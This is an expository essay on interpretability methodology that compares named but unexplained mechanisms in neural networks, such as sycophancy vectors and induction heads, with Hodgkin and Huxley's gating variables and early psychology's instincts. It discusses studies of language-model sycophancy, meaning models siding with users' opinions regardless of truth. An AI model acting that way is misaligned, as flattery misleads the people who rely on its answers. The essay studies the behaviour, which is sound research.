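# Named but unexplained mechanisms as working hypotheses in interpretability

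## What it means to name a mechanism before explaining it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Programmers don't write the procedures a network follows. Training adjusts its numerical weights until it performs well, so researchers have to work backwards to find out how it does so. They measure internal states, alter them, watch what changes, and name the things that seem to matter. The name often comes well before the explanation. "Knowledge neuron" and "introspective awareness" both entered the literature as placeholder names for something inside a network whose workings nobody could yet fully describe.

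A language model is sycophantic when it sides with the user's stated opinion whether or not that opinion is right. Researchers can pair agreeing answers with disagreeing ones, record the model's internal numbers for each, and average the differences to get a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests a vector of this type on Gemma and Qwen models. Subtracting it at one layer weakens the model's preference for the agreeing answer. "The sycophancy vector" seems like the natural name for it.

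The same study gives a reason to hesitate over the name. It also tried persona vectors, which are directions associated with roles such as critical or conformist ones, and these rivalled the purpose-built vector at lowering sycophancy although nobody had built them for that. If lowering sycophancy is enough to make something a "sycophancy vector", several different vectors qualify. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) further complicates the name, since it treats sycophancy as several internal representations and tries to separate them. Colleagues who read "sycophancy vector" will expect it to work on new prompts, leave other behaviour alone, and have something to do with why the model flatters people, but the experiment that produced the vector tested none of this.

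### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers called activations. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

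Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so a component in an early layer can affect one in a much later layer without a direct link between them. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. In the decoder-only models that generate text, information flows only from left to right. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out that this lets researchers trace how earlier tokens influence later predictions. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, and their individual units are the network's neurons.

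Researchers rarely find a neuron that represents only one idea, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, describes this problem, which is called polysemanticity. Much of the work has therefore moved from neurons to features, where a feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for some property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more minimally as a subspace of the activations, and treats whether it means anything to a human reader as a separate question that needs its own evidence. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Researchers usually identify one by finding a sub-network that closely reproduces the whole model's performance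 on a narrow task.

### Four tests and what a positive result shows

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence for a named part using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates three kinds of question, from easiest to hardest: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether, in a particular case that has already happened, changing one would have changed the other. Evidence that answers an easier question does not settle a harder one.

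A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property out of activations. When a probe can distinguish a layer's activations on prompts that a model refuses from those on prompts that it answers, Joshi and colleagues, who use refusal as their running example, conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Probes also have some learning capacity of their own. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, without proper baselines, many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats linear probes and attention visualisations as useful clues that are not mechanistic explanations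 by themselves.

Ablation goes further because it interferes with the model. The researcher removes a component or sets its output to zero, then checks what stops working. If the model stops refusing, refusal depended on that component for those prompts and that method of removal. This doesn't show what the component does. Removing a fuse silences a radio, but the fuse doesn't receive the broadcast. If the model still refuses, the component may still be involved, since the network may have other pathways to the same output. A good result on one set of prompts also may not hold on another. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a circuit that looked sound on the test set turned out to be brittle when the prompts changed.

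Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. A researcher might run the model on a harmful request and on a harmless one, copy the output of one attention head from the first run into the second, and see whether the model now refuses the harmless request. If it does, that head's output is sufficient, on average and in this setting, to shift the behaviour. Papers often report such a result as the discovery of *the* mechanism for the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues object that this implies necessity and uniqueness, which the experiment did not establish. The behaviour might have occurred without the head, and a different set of components might do equally well. Patching in both directions, to restore a behaviour in one run and destroy it in the other, provides some of the missing evidence but not all of it.

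Steering is the procedure from the sycophancy example. If h is the residual stream at some layer, v the vector and α a number that sets the strength, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the model carry on. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) puts the contrast with probing plainly: a probe measures along a direction, and steering intervenes along one. What a positive steering result establishes is a means of control. Even that depends on a good many choices. *Playing Devil's Advocate* added its vectors at all token positions and compared them with random vectors of the same strength, a sensible control, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb a model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found it more effective to steer only the final token at each step of generation. It searched for strengths that moved the sycophancy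 rate while keeping answers that fell into neither category to at most 10%, since a jump in such answers meant that the steering was damaging the model's output. "The sycophancy vector" thus names slightly different things in the two studies, each with its own procedure behind it.

Probing and steering can also give conflicting results. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes cases in earlier work where the separation of examples along a direction showed little correlation with steering success. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers one explanation. If a concept is absent from the residual stream at a given layer, no steering method will work there. If it is present in a form that no straight line separates, the usual difference-of-averages vector fails. If it lines up with the directions that the model converts into words,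 steering works. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, a measure of this alignment predicted the strength of the steering effect.

That finding complicates the naming of vectors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* approximates the effect of an added vector as its contribution when the model turns its internal state into words. If this approximation holds, a vector could make "I agree" less likely by changing the scores of output words, without affecting whatever usually leads the model to agree. Joshi and colleagues ask for more evidence before anyone says that the model represents the concept. The vector should keep its effect on new kinds of prompt, change the concept without changing others, and ideally combine with the model's other computations in a predictable way.

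### Names that explain nothing and names that summarise

Philosophers and psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone steered neural networks. The standard joke about it comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and the examiners applaud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a modern version, in which attributing a "hallucinogenic virtue" to a powder redescribes its capacity to cause hallucinations without explaining it. "The model flattered the user less because we subtracted the sycophancy vector" has nearly the same flaw if the vector got its name only because subtracting it makes the model flatter less.

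The candidate's answer still has some use. It attributes sleep to the opium rather than to the patient's expectations or the doctor's bedside manner, and a chemist could use that to decide where to look. But it doesn't explain how opium causes sleep, so it is a mistake to end the inquiry there.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI programmers who gave their data structures labels such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics, and then credited the program with understanding and goals. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks as well as programs: a system that does well on a test with "reading comprehension" in its description makes headlines for reading better than people. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its name suggests. McDermott's remedy, quoted in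 Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, was to replace the suggestive name with a meaningless code and see whether the system was still impressive. A program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind seems less clever once STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073. If a steering vector is renamed in the same way, what remains is a procedure for computing it and a table of measured effects.

A bare summary of that sort can be good science, and the psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) explained when. They separated two kinds of theoretical term that their colleagues were using interchangeably. An intervening variable only summarises observed relations. Their example from physics is electrical resistance. To state a wire's resistance is only to state how much current a given voltage will produce in it. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, refers to something supposed to exist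 beyond the observations that led to it. Observations support statements about electrons, but those statements mean more than any list of observations.

Their main case from psychology was habit strength, a quantity in the learning theory of Clark Hull. Hull defined it by a formula:

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the mismatch in time between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters on the right-hand side are constants fitted to the data, so asking whether habit strength "really exists" is only asking whether behaviour follows the formula. MacCorquodale and Meehl added that the grouping is a matter of convenience. One could give the last bracket its own name, such as "cumulative reinforcement", or multiply some brackets together and name the product. They counted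 15 alternative sets of variables that fit the same data equally well. Similarly, in interpretability, Joshi and colleagues point out that when researchers fit a set of internal coordinates to a model's activations with no further constraint, an invertible remixing of those coordinates fits just as well, so the quality of the fit doesn't show what any single coordinate stands for.

A hypothetical construct is riskier because it can be false even when the observed law it explains holds. From the assumption that a gas consists of small colliding particles, a physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but the law alone does not imply that there are particles. MacCorquodale and Meehl called this additional content surplus meaning, a term they borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. They accepted hypothetical constructs, which physics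 could not do without, as long as they were compatible with what was already known in neighbouring sciences, especially the science one level down.

The two psychologists worried about writers sliding from one kind of term to the other, and their example was Freud's libido. A writer introduces libido as shorthand for a person's sexual needs or basic strivings. Some chapters later, libido flows, gets dammed up, turns into anxiety and returns to earlier channels, and the writer uses these properties to explain symptoms. The writer has never said that the nervous system contains something fluid-like, or offered evidence for it. The psychologists rejected libido as a cause only tentatively, because they allowed that some undiscovered process might turn out to have the right formal properties.

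The meaning of "sycophancy vector" can change in the same way. The term starts as a label for an average difference between two sets of activations. A later paper may state that the vector "drives" sycophancy, or that a safety method "removes the model's sycophancy", and so treat the label as the name of a cause inside the model. That claim could be true, but it needs evidence that the averaging did not provide.

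### Sketches, schemas and filler terms

A dormitive virtue lacks a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so as to produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end condition. The activities are essential to this definition. Listing the parts of a synapse explains little until one adds that transmitter molecules diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors. If A leads to B and B to C, the explanation lies in how each step produces the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a looser definition, now widely accepted, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition does not require regularity, so a mechanism may work only once.

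A mechanism schema is a description of a mechanism that leaves out available detail. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because a biologist can fill in the particular sequences and describe what happens at each arrow. In a mechanism sketch, the detail is missing because nobody has it yet. A reader who sees only boxes and arrows may not know which of the two they are looking at.

Early research on how cells make proteins provides an example of a sketch. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that traced the energy supply and marked where in the cell proteins form. As Machamer and colleagues observe, it had no step that put the amino acids in the order that defines a protein. James Watson's 1954 diagram supplied one. Strands of RNA would have holes of different shapes, each amino acid would drop into the hole that fitted it, and neighbours would then bond. This was a how-possibly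 model, a description of parts and activities that could produce the result, and it agreed with the evidence then available that RNA was involved. Biologists later found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of the cell's RNA sits, is very similar across species even though their DNA differs greatly, so the holes would vary too little to produce such varied proteins.

A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that actually produce the phenomenon. A model can reproduce the right outputs without doing this. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver gives the example of multiplying with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales, which yields correct products but reveals nothing about how most people multiply. His main case is the 1952 model of the nerve impulse, whose makers denied that it was an explanation.

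Craver also describes words that hide the gaps in a sketch, which he calls filler terms. His list includes "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Each marks the place of an activity without specifying it. A filler term, like a black box or a question mark in a diagram, is harmless when people acknowledge it as a placeholder for future work, or when they can replace it on request with something the field already understands, as biologists can with "coding" in the case of DNA. It becomes a barrier to progress when it covers a failure of understanding. If "encode" stands for a process nobody can specify, and people forget that the word was provisional, they have what Craver calls "only an illusion of understanding".

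Whether a word meets this condition depends partly on who uses it. "This layer encodes refusal" is harmless from a researcher who could list what the explanation lacks, but misleading from one who thinks the matter is settled. That makes the condition hard to check from published text, though Joshi and colleagues have tried something close. They compared the strength of the wording with the strength of the method for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In roughly half, the wording could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, and "encodes" was one of the verbs that caused this. These are only possible overstatements, because the team assigned verbs to levels of causal strength themselves, and researchers may use such verbs out of convention without meaning them so strongly.

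Craver gives a practical reason to look for the mechanism behind a control that already works, which is that knowing how a thing works shows when it will stop working. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. The few that succeeded seem to have followed a simple rule of inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept doing this when Povinelli turned the tube over, even though the trap could no longer catch anything. Steering and model editing have similar limits, which a researcher who doesn't know the mechanism discovers only when the method fails. Joshi and colleagues cite steering vectors whose effects become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's stored facts that revert when someone paraphrases the question.

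### Three claims in one name

A person who calls something "the sycophancy vector" may be making any of three claims, and the word does not show which.

The existence claim is that the model itself has a stable state or distinction that the vector picks out, which computing the vector does not establish. *From Stories to Features* (2026) provides evidence for claims of this kind with 1,036 vectors, each built from a set of stories and named after a concept. To check that neighbouring vectors were not duplicates, it split each concept's stories in half, made a vector from each half, and compared the disagreement between the halves with the distance to the nearest other concept. In all three models, and for every concept, the distance was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. So the directions are distinct and repeatable. This does not show that their names are right, because the two halves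 would agree just as well if the stories for one concept also happened to share a setting or a tone.

The role claim is that the thing does a certain job. Steering mainly shows what a researcher can make a vector do, which may differ from what the corresponding state does when nobody interferes. Ablation and patching come closer to testing ordinary operation, with the limits already described. The persona vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* are relevant here because, if vectors built for other purposes lower sycophancy about as well as a sycophancy vector does, then lowering sycophancy can't show that the sycophancy vector has that job.

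The mechanism claim is that we know how the thing does its job. For sycophancy, this would mean identifying which components write the relevant state into the residual stream, what in the prompt activates them, which later components read the state, and how their activity produces an agreeable answer. None of the four tests establishes all this alone. A researcher has to combine many results into a description of the parts, their activities and their organisation, then check that description against the model. Philosophers disagree about whether a full account of a thing's function might explain it without such detail. Even if it does, showing how the thing works requires different evidence from showing what it does.

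The protein story shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. RNA exists and carries the order of the amino acids, but the holes Watson proposed do not exist. Because his model was specific about the mechanism, biologists could refute that part and keep looking for the right one. What to do with a name also depends on which claim fails. If the thing doesn't exist, researchers have to drop the name. If it exists but does a different job, it needs a new name. If it does the job but nobody has explained how, the name can stay, as long as the people who use it can still say what remains unexplained.

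## Gating variables and instincts: two placeholders from earlier science

For about twenty years, physiologists used a quantity, *n*, without knowing what it represented in a nerve cell, and using it helped them find out. In earlier decades, psychologists had explained much human behaviour by "instincts", most of which led to no further discoveries.

### The variable n

A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane that travels along the fibre. By 1952 physiologists had good evidence that the membrane first lets sodium ions in and then potassium ions out, but they didn't know how. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) noted in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* that nobody yet knew even the membrane's thickness or composition.

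They worked on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre wide enough to hold an electrode along its length. In a voltage clamp, a circuit holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter measures the current that flows. From these currents Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the membrane's conductance for potassium, which is a measure of how easily potassium ions cross it. They described the conductance with two equations:

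potassium conductance = g_max · n⁴

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here g_max is the largest conductance the membrane can reach, and n is a dimensionless number between 0 and 1. The rates α and β depend only on the voltage. When the experimenter depolarises the membrane (reduces its resting voltage), α rises and β falls, so n rises to a new level over a few milliseconds.

The model's usual value for g_max is 36 millisiemens per square centimetre (mS/cm²). At rest n is about 0.32, and 0.32⁴ is about 0.0105, so the conductance is about 0.38 mS/cm². If the experimenter depolarises the membrane by 38 millivolts, n settles near 0.8. 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, so the conductance rises to about 14.7 mS/cm². A 2.5-fold rise in n has therefore increased the conductance 39-fold.

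Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to fit the shape of their conductance curves. After a depolarisation, the conductance rose only after a delay, but it began to fall as soon as the voltage returned to rest. A quantity that approaches its new level exponentially starts changing immediately in both directions. Raising it to the fourth power delays the rise, which follows (1 − e^(−t))⁴, but not the fall, which follows e^(−4t). A fifth or sixth power would have matched the initial delay better, but they did not think the improvement worth the extra complication.

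Hodgkin and Huxley also gave n a possible physical meaning. If potassium ions can cross the membrane only where four similar charged particles have all moved to a certain position in it, then n is the proportion of particles in that position, and n⁴ is the chance that all four at a given site are there. They offered this picture as an illustration and warned that it was unlikely to be correct. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, n was an intervening variable, which summarised measurements, and the four particles were a hypothetical construct. Hodgkin and Huxley kept the two separate, which the writers on libido had failed to do.

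### What the equations explained

Hodgkin and Huxley used two variables for the sodium conductance because it rises and then falls even if the depolarisation continues. They wrote it as a maximum conductance multiplied by m³h, where m describes the rise and h the decline. They fitted every constant to voltage-clamp records, then calculated how an unclamped axon would behave, with no further adjustments.

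To find the speed of an impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess a speed and solve the equations step by step. The calculated voltage returned to rest only if the guess was right, and otherwise headed towards plus or minus infinity. They calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 measured in the same fibre. The equations also gave roughly the right threshold, shape of impulse, and length for the period afterwards in which the axon can't fire again. But the calculated peaks were too sharp, which they traced to a delay that a higher power in the equations would have captured. The calculated exchange of potassium per impulse was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

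Hodgkin and Huxley denied that this success showed their equations to be "anything more than an empirical description of the time-course" of the permeability changes. They wrote that equations of a very different form might have done as well, and that the good fit was no evidence for the particles they had in mind. Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predict where the planets will appear without describing what moves them.

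The comparison fits n better than it fits the whole model. Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to have established that permeability changes like those they had measured were enough to explain the impulse, but they said they could not explain how the membrane changed its permeability. Craver grants that the known facts about ions and membranes already amounted to a partial explanation. So in 1952 physiologists had a mechanism for the impulse with one unexplained step, and n described how that step behaved.

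### How channels replaced the variable

The measurements also limited what the missing step could be. At a fixed depolarisation, the sodium current followed the same time course whether it flowed inward or outward, so the mechanism had to respond to voltage, not current. A change of only 4 millivolts could multiply the sodium conductance by e (about 2.7). A single charge moving in the membrane's electric field would need about 25 millivolts to have the same effect, so the moving part had to behave as though it carried about six charges.

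Moving charge is a current, and Hodgkin and Huxley found no sign of one beyond the ionic current. They estimated that any such current could hardly exceed a few per cent of the maximum sodium current. From this they inferred that the active sites were sparse and that many ions crossed at each one.

Hodgkin and Huxley had already used such reasoning against a hypothesis of their own. In 1949 they had proposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule took sodium ions across the membrane one at a time. They later found that the sodium current rose slowly. With such a carrier, a rise that slow would have required a large outward current first, and their recordings showed none. They dropped that version but did not rule out every kind of carrier.

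In the following decade, Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille began to argue that ions pass through water-filled pores in proteins, with gates that open and close. Craver quotes Hille's recollection that, between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. The word was then a filler term. Hodgkin later recalled that electrical recordings could not settle the matter because they gave only general information about the class of system involved.

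Other kinds of evidence identified the mechanism behind the gating variables. In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla recorded the small current that the gating charges produce when they move, which had been too faint for the 1952 experiments to detect. In 1984 Shosaku Numa's group in Kyoto published the amino-acid sequence of a sodium channel. It has four similar domains, each with a segment that carries positive charges at regular intervals, and later experiments showed that this segment forms the core of the voltage sensor. Voltage-gated potassium channels have four subunits, each with its own sensor, around a central pore. Roderick MacKinnon's laboratory published the atomic structure of a mammalian potassium channel of this type in 2005. When the membrane depolarises, the charged segments shift outward and the pore opens.

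Craver calls the match between the four subunits and the exponent in n⁴ imperfect and fortuitous. The 1952 paper supports him, since Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power as a compromise and thought that a fifth or sixth might fit better. They also imagined negative charges moving inward, whereas the real ones are positive and move outward, which has the same electrical effect. The constraints they put on the mechanism held up better than this picture, since the membrane does contain sparse sites, each of which has a large mobile charge and passes a great many ions.

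### Instincts and their collectors

In 1890, the psychologist William James argued that humans have instincts, as other animals do. Ellsworth Faris called this belief commonplace in *Are Instincts Data or Hypotheses?* (1921), but he found little agreement about which instincts humans have. William McDougall, whose 1908 textbook made instincts the foundation of social psychology, listed 11. James Angell listed 17 the same year, and Robert Woodworth listed 110 in 1921. Other writers attributed wars to an instinct of pugnacity and labour unrest to instincts that society had failed to satisfy.

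In *Instinct* (1924), the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard documented how people used the word "instinct". He and his assistants searched 495 books by 412 authors, mostly in psychology and the social sciences but including some novels and travel writing. They collected 14,046 cases, which he sorted into 5,759 types.

Only 1,594 of the types in that total, from 323 authors, named a specific instinct in the singular, so the total is not a count of the instincts that psychologists believed in. Nearly half of the types, 2,474, came from phrases containing "instinctive", "instinctively" or an equivalent such as "innate". Another 843 were vague descriptions, such as "crude" or "fine" instincts, and 849 were plural groups, such as "the criminal instincts". Bernard sometimes counted near-synonyms separately, and he thought that most of the entries were not instincts at all.

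Even the smaller figure includes an instinct to get up in the morning, a girl's instinct to arrange her hair, and an instinct to avoid eating apples from one's own orchard. Bernard wrote that "there seems to be no law of diminishing returns" in collecting instincts, since his list kept growing at almost the same rate when he consulted more authors.

The list of instincts also contained opposites, such as gregariousness and solitude, curiosity and aversion to novelty, and cooperation and refusal. A writer with such a list can find an instinct for whatever a person does. In 1931 the psychologist Edwin Holt mocked this practice as "word magic," in which a man who joins his fellows has the herd instinct and a man who walks alone has the anti-social one.

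Bernard traced the trouble to how people named instincts. Most named an instinct after the purpose an action served, but one purpose can involve many different processes in the body. Naming an instinct after the response was not much more reliable, since one investigator had found 47 groups of causes for crying. Instincts with different names could also involve the same process. One popular list separated fighting for mates from fighting to protect oneself, though both probably use the same nerves and muscles. Bernard wanted psychologists to classify instincts by their nerve pathways, but admitted that the work of tracing them had only just begun.

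### The charge of circularity

Knight Dunlap of Johns Hopkins University had started the controversy in 1919. In *Are There Any Instincts?* he accepted the adjective "instinctive" for any response an animal has not learned, but he objected to the noun. A 1922 newspaper article, *Is Instinct Just a Habit?*, quotes his comparison of an animal's tendency to react with a bell's tendency to ring when someone presses the button. Nobody thinks the bell contains a ringing tendency in addition to its wiring, but by listing instincts, psychologists had come to talk about them as things.

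In *Instinct and Desire*, Dunlap later summed up the old conception as "mere teleological classifications of behavior", meaning that psychologists had grouped actions by their purposes and then ascribed each group to a vaguely described inherited mechanism. This amounts to a charge of circularity, because if the only evidence for an instinct of pugnacity is that people fight, the instinct can't explain why they fight.

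Zing-Yang Kuo's "Giving up Instincts in Psychology" (1921) began as a seminar paper against McDougall, which Kuo wrote as a third-year student at Berkeley. He argued that to call a behaviour an instinct is only to admit that nobody has studied how it develops. He later studied how rat-killing develops in cats. Most kittens that grew up with a mother who killed rats became rat-killers, but few of those that grew up alongside rats did. Cats may still inherit something relevant to hunting, but a psychologist who called rat-killing an instinct and looked no further could have missed the effect of upbringing.

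In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), McDougall answered Dunlap and the philosopher John Dewey. Dewey had praised McDougall's approach in 1917 but turned against it five years later. He had objected that psychologists disagreed about the number and nature of instincts, and McDougall replied that this was a reason to improve the lists. McDougall also accused his critics of confusing an activity with the disposition behind it. He argued that a disposition was a lasting feature of mental structure, and that listing dispositions was no stranger than an anatomist listing the muscles.

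The reply about disagreement is fair, since sciences often begin with bad lists. The comparison with muscles is weaker. An anatomist can find a muscle in a body that isn't moving, but McDougall held that an instinct "can only be defined in terms of its expressions". He told instincts apart by the emotion that accompanied each. If people in many different situations reliably felt the same emotion and pursued the same goal, that would be some evidence for a common cause. But emotion was one of the expressions that defined the instinct, so he still had no way to identify the disposition independently of its expressions.

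Dunlap proposed replacing instincts with desires, but desires soon had the same problem. By 1927 social psychologists had named at least 23 basic desires, and sex was the only one on every list.

Ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour that Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen developed from the 1930s, offered a better defence of the term "instinct". They applied it to particular movements in particular species and looked for the stimuli that triggered them. A greylag goose retrieves an egg from outside its nest by hooking its bill over the egg and drawing it back. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway through, the goose often completes the movement anyway. A male stickleback defending its territory will attack a crude model with a red underside more readily than a lifelike one without red. Researchers can test whether such claims are wrong by repainting the model, or by raising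 an animal away from its own kind and seeing whether the movement still appears.

Isolation experiments proved less than the ethologists hoped. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that they exclude only some kinds of learning, because an isolated animal can still learn from its own body and surroundings. To explain what drove the movements, Lorenz described an energy that builds up like fluid in a tank until a stimulus releases it, but this energy has the same difficulty as the libido. Ethology made some claims about instincts testable, but only by dropping most of what the word "instinct" had covered in 1920, and it left the workings of the nervous system largely unexplained.

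### Differences that were visible at the time

In 1952 nobody had isolated an ion channel. Biologists now know the channel's structure, which makes it easy to prefer the gating variable n to "instinct", but two of the obvious contrasts between the cases are mistaken.

Hodgkin and Huxley presented their picture as provisional. They admitted that variables other than n would also have worked, and the same is true of most quantities researchers obtain by fitting curves. McDougall also presented his account as provisional, in a way. According to J. R. Kantor's *The Problem of Instincts and Its Relation to Social Psychology* (1923), McDougall held that instinct is and must remain a hypothesis. Kantor asked what use a hypothesis could be if it had no connection with the events it was supposed to account for.

 

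A clearer difference was that researchers could calculate n before they knew what the axon would do, whereas psychologists had no procedure for measuring a man's pugnacity before he got into a fight. Two laboratories with the same voltage-clamp records and fitting rule would calculate nearly the same n, and could then predict the speed of an impulse that neither had used in the fitting.

The people using the two vocabularies also responded differently to new facts. Hodgkin and Huxley kept the same three variables, n, m and h, when they moved from clamped membranes to thresholds, travelling impulses and small oscillations, and they reported the errors in their calculations. Writers on instinct tended to name a new instinct for each new kind of behaviour, so Bernard's list kept growing. They had few errors to report, because a list containing opposite instincts can fit almost any result.

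Gating variables also gave later researchers a clearer idea of what to look for than instincts did. After the squid experiments, researchers could look for a large mobile charge, sparse sites and a time course in milliseconds. An anatomist looking for the basis of "ambition" and "pride" could not tell from the names whether to expect one pathway or two. Bernard, a contemporary, raised this example in 1924.

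Part of the contrast comes from the subject matter. An isolated squid axon is far simpler than a person in society, and no psychologist of 1920 could have held ambition fixed in an experiment, as a voltage clamp holds the voltage across an axon's membrane. But psychologists could have made narrower claims, as the ethologists did with geese and sticklebacks. An observer in 1952 also could not have used any of these signs to tell whether the four particles existed. Some form of carrier was still possible then, and it would have had to fit the same measurements.

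## Attention heads named for what they seem to do

Researchers name many attention heads after the job they seem to do, such as previous-token heads, name movers, value fetchers and induction heads. Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley, who had a variable with no known mechanism behind it, the researchers who named the induction head could explain how it worked, though only in very small models. The difficulties began when people used the name for heads in larger models, where nobody could trace the mechanism in the same detail.

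### How an induction head works

Suppose that a story mentions "Vernon Dursley" and, a page later, reaches the word "Vernon" again. A good model should give "Dursley" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never came up in training. (For simplicity, treat each name as one token, although real models often split "Dursley" into several.)

At each position in the text, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every position so far. The better the match, the more weight that position gets, and researchers say that the head "attends" to it. The head then moves information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. If x_j is the residual stream at position j,

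weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query_i · key_j)

output at i = Σ_j weight(i, j) · W x_j

Softmax turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The matrix W determines what the head moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stressed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that where a head attends is separate from what it moves, because different parameters control each.

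Induction takes two heads in different layers. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and records in the residual stream there that the preceding token was "Vernon". At the second "Vernon", the induction head produces a query that matches any position preceded by "Vernon". The key at "Dursley" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there. The head then copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, call this link between the heads K-composition, because the second head's keys are computed using what the first head wrote.

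This mechanism needs more than one attention layer. A head in the first layer could attend to the first "Vernon", but the residual stream at that position holds nothing about "Dursley", which comes later in the text. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

They studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Such a model's computation can be written as a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores, and a researcher can examine the weight matrices along each path separately. The evidence for the circuit therefore came from the weights as well as the model's behaviour. The circuit is a mechanism by the standard of Machamer and colleagues because it has parts (two heads), activities (matching and copying) and an organisation (the second head reads what the first one wrote).

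A description this specific also predicts mistakes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed in training. The model got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which the passage repeats. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

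### From a mechanism to a score

The name "induction head" comes from the inductive inference that if B followed A before, it will probably do so again. Olsson and colleagues admitted that the 2021 work had been "a bit vague" about which heads deserved the name. It had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Because weights were much harder to analyse in large models with feed-forward blocks, they replaced this loose usage with an operational definition.

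To identify induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. An induction head is any head that, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score. Since the tokens are random, the model can't do this from phrases it memorised in training.

The new definition lets researchers search any model for induction heads, but a head can now qualify without anyone having checked whether a previous-token head supplies its keys. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this change and said they would have to show separately that the behaviour coincided with the known mechanism in small models.

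They then proposed that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to better predict the later part. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. By the end of training, the loss was about 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) lower at the 500th token, so the correct token typically received about 1.5 times as much probability there as at the 50th.

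Much of the evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from tracking 34 transformers during training. The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

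Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

new key_j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This change takes over the function of the previous-token head, so a one-layer model should be able to form induction heads. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than those without the change. The team also removed heads from trained models, and in small attention-only ones, nearly all the in-context learning measured by the score seemed to come from induction heads.

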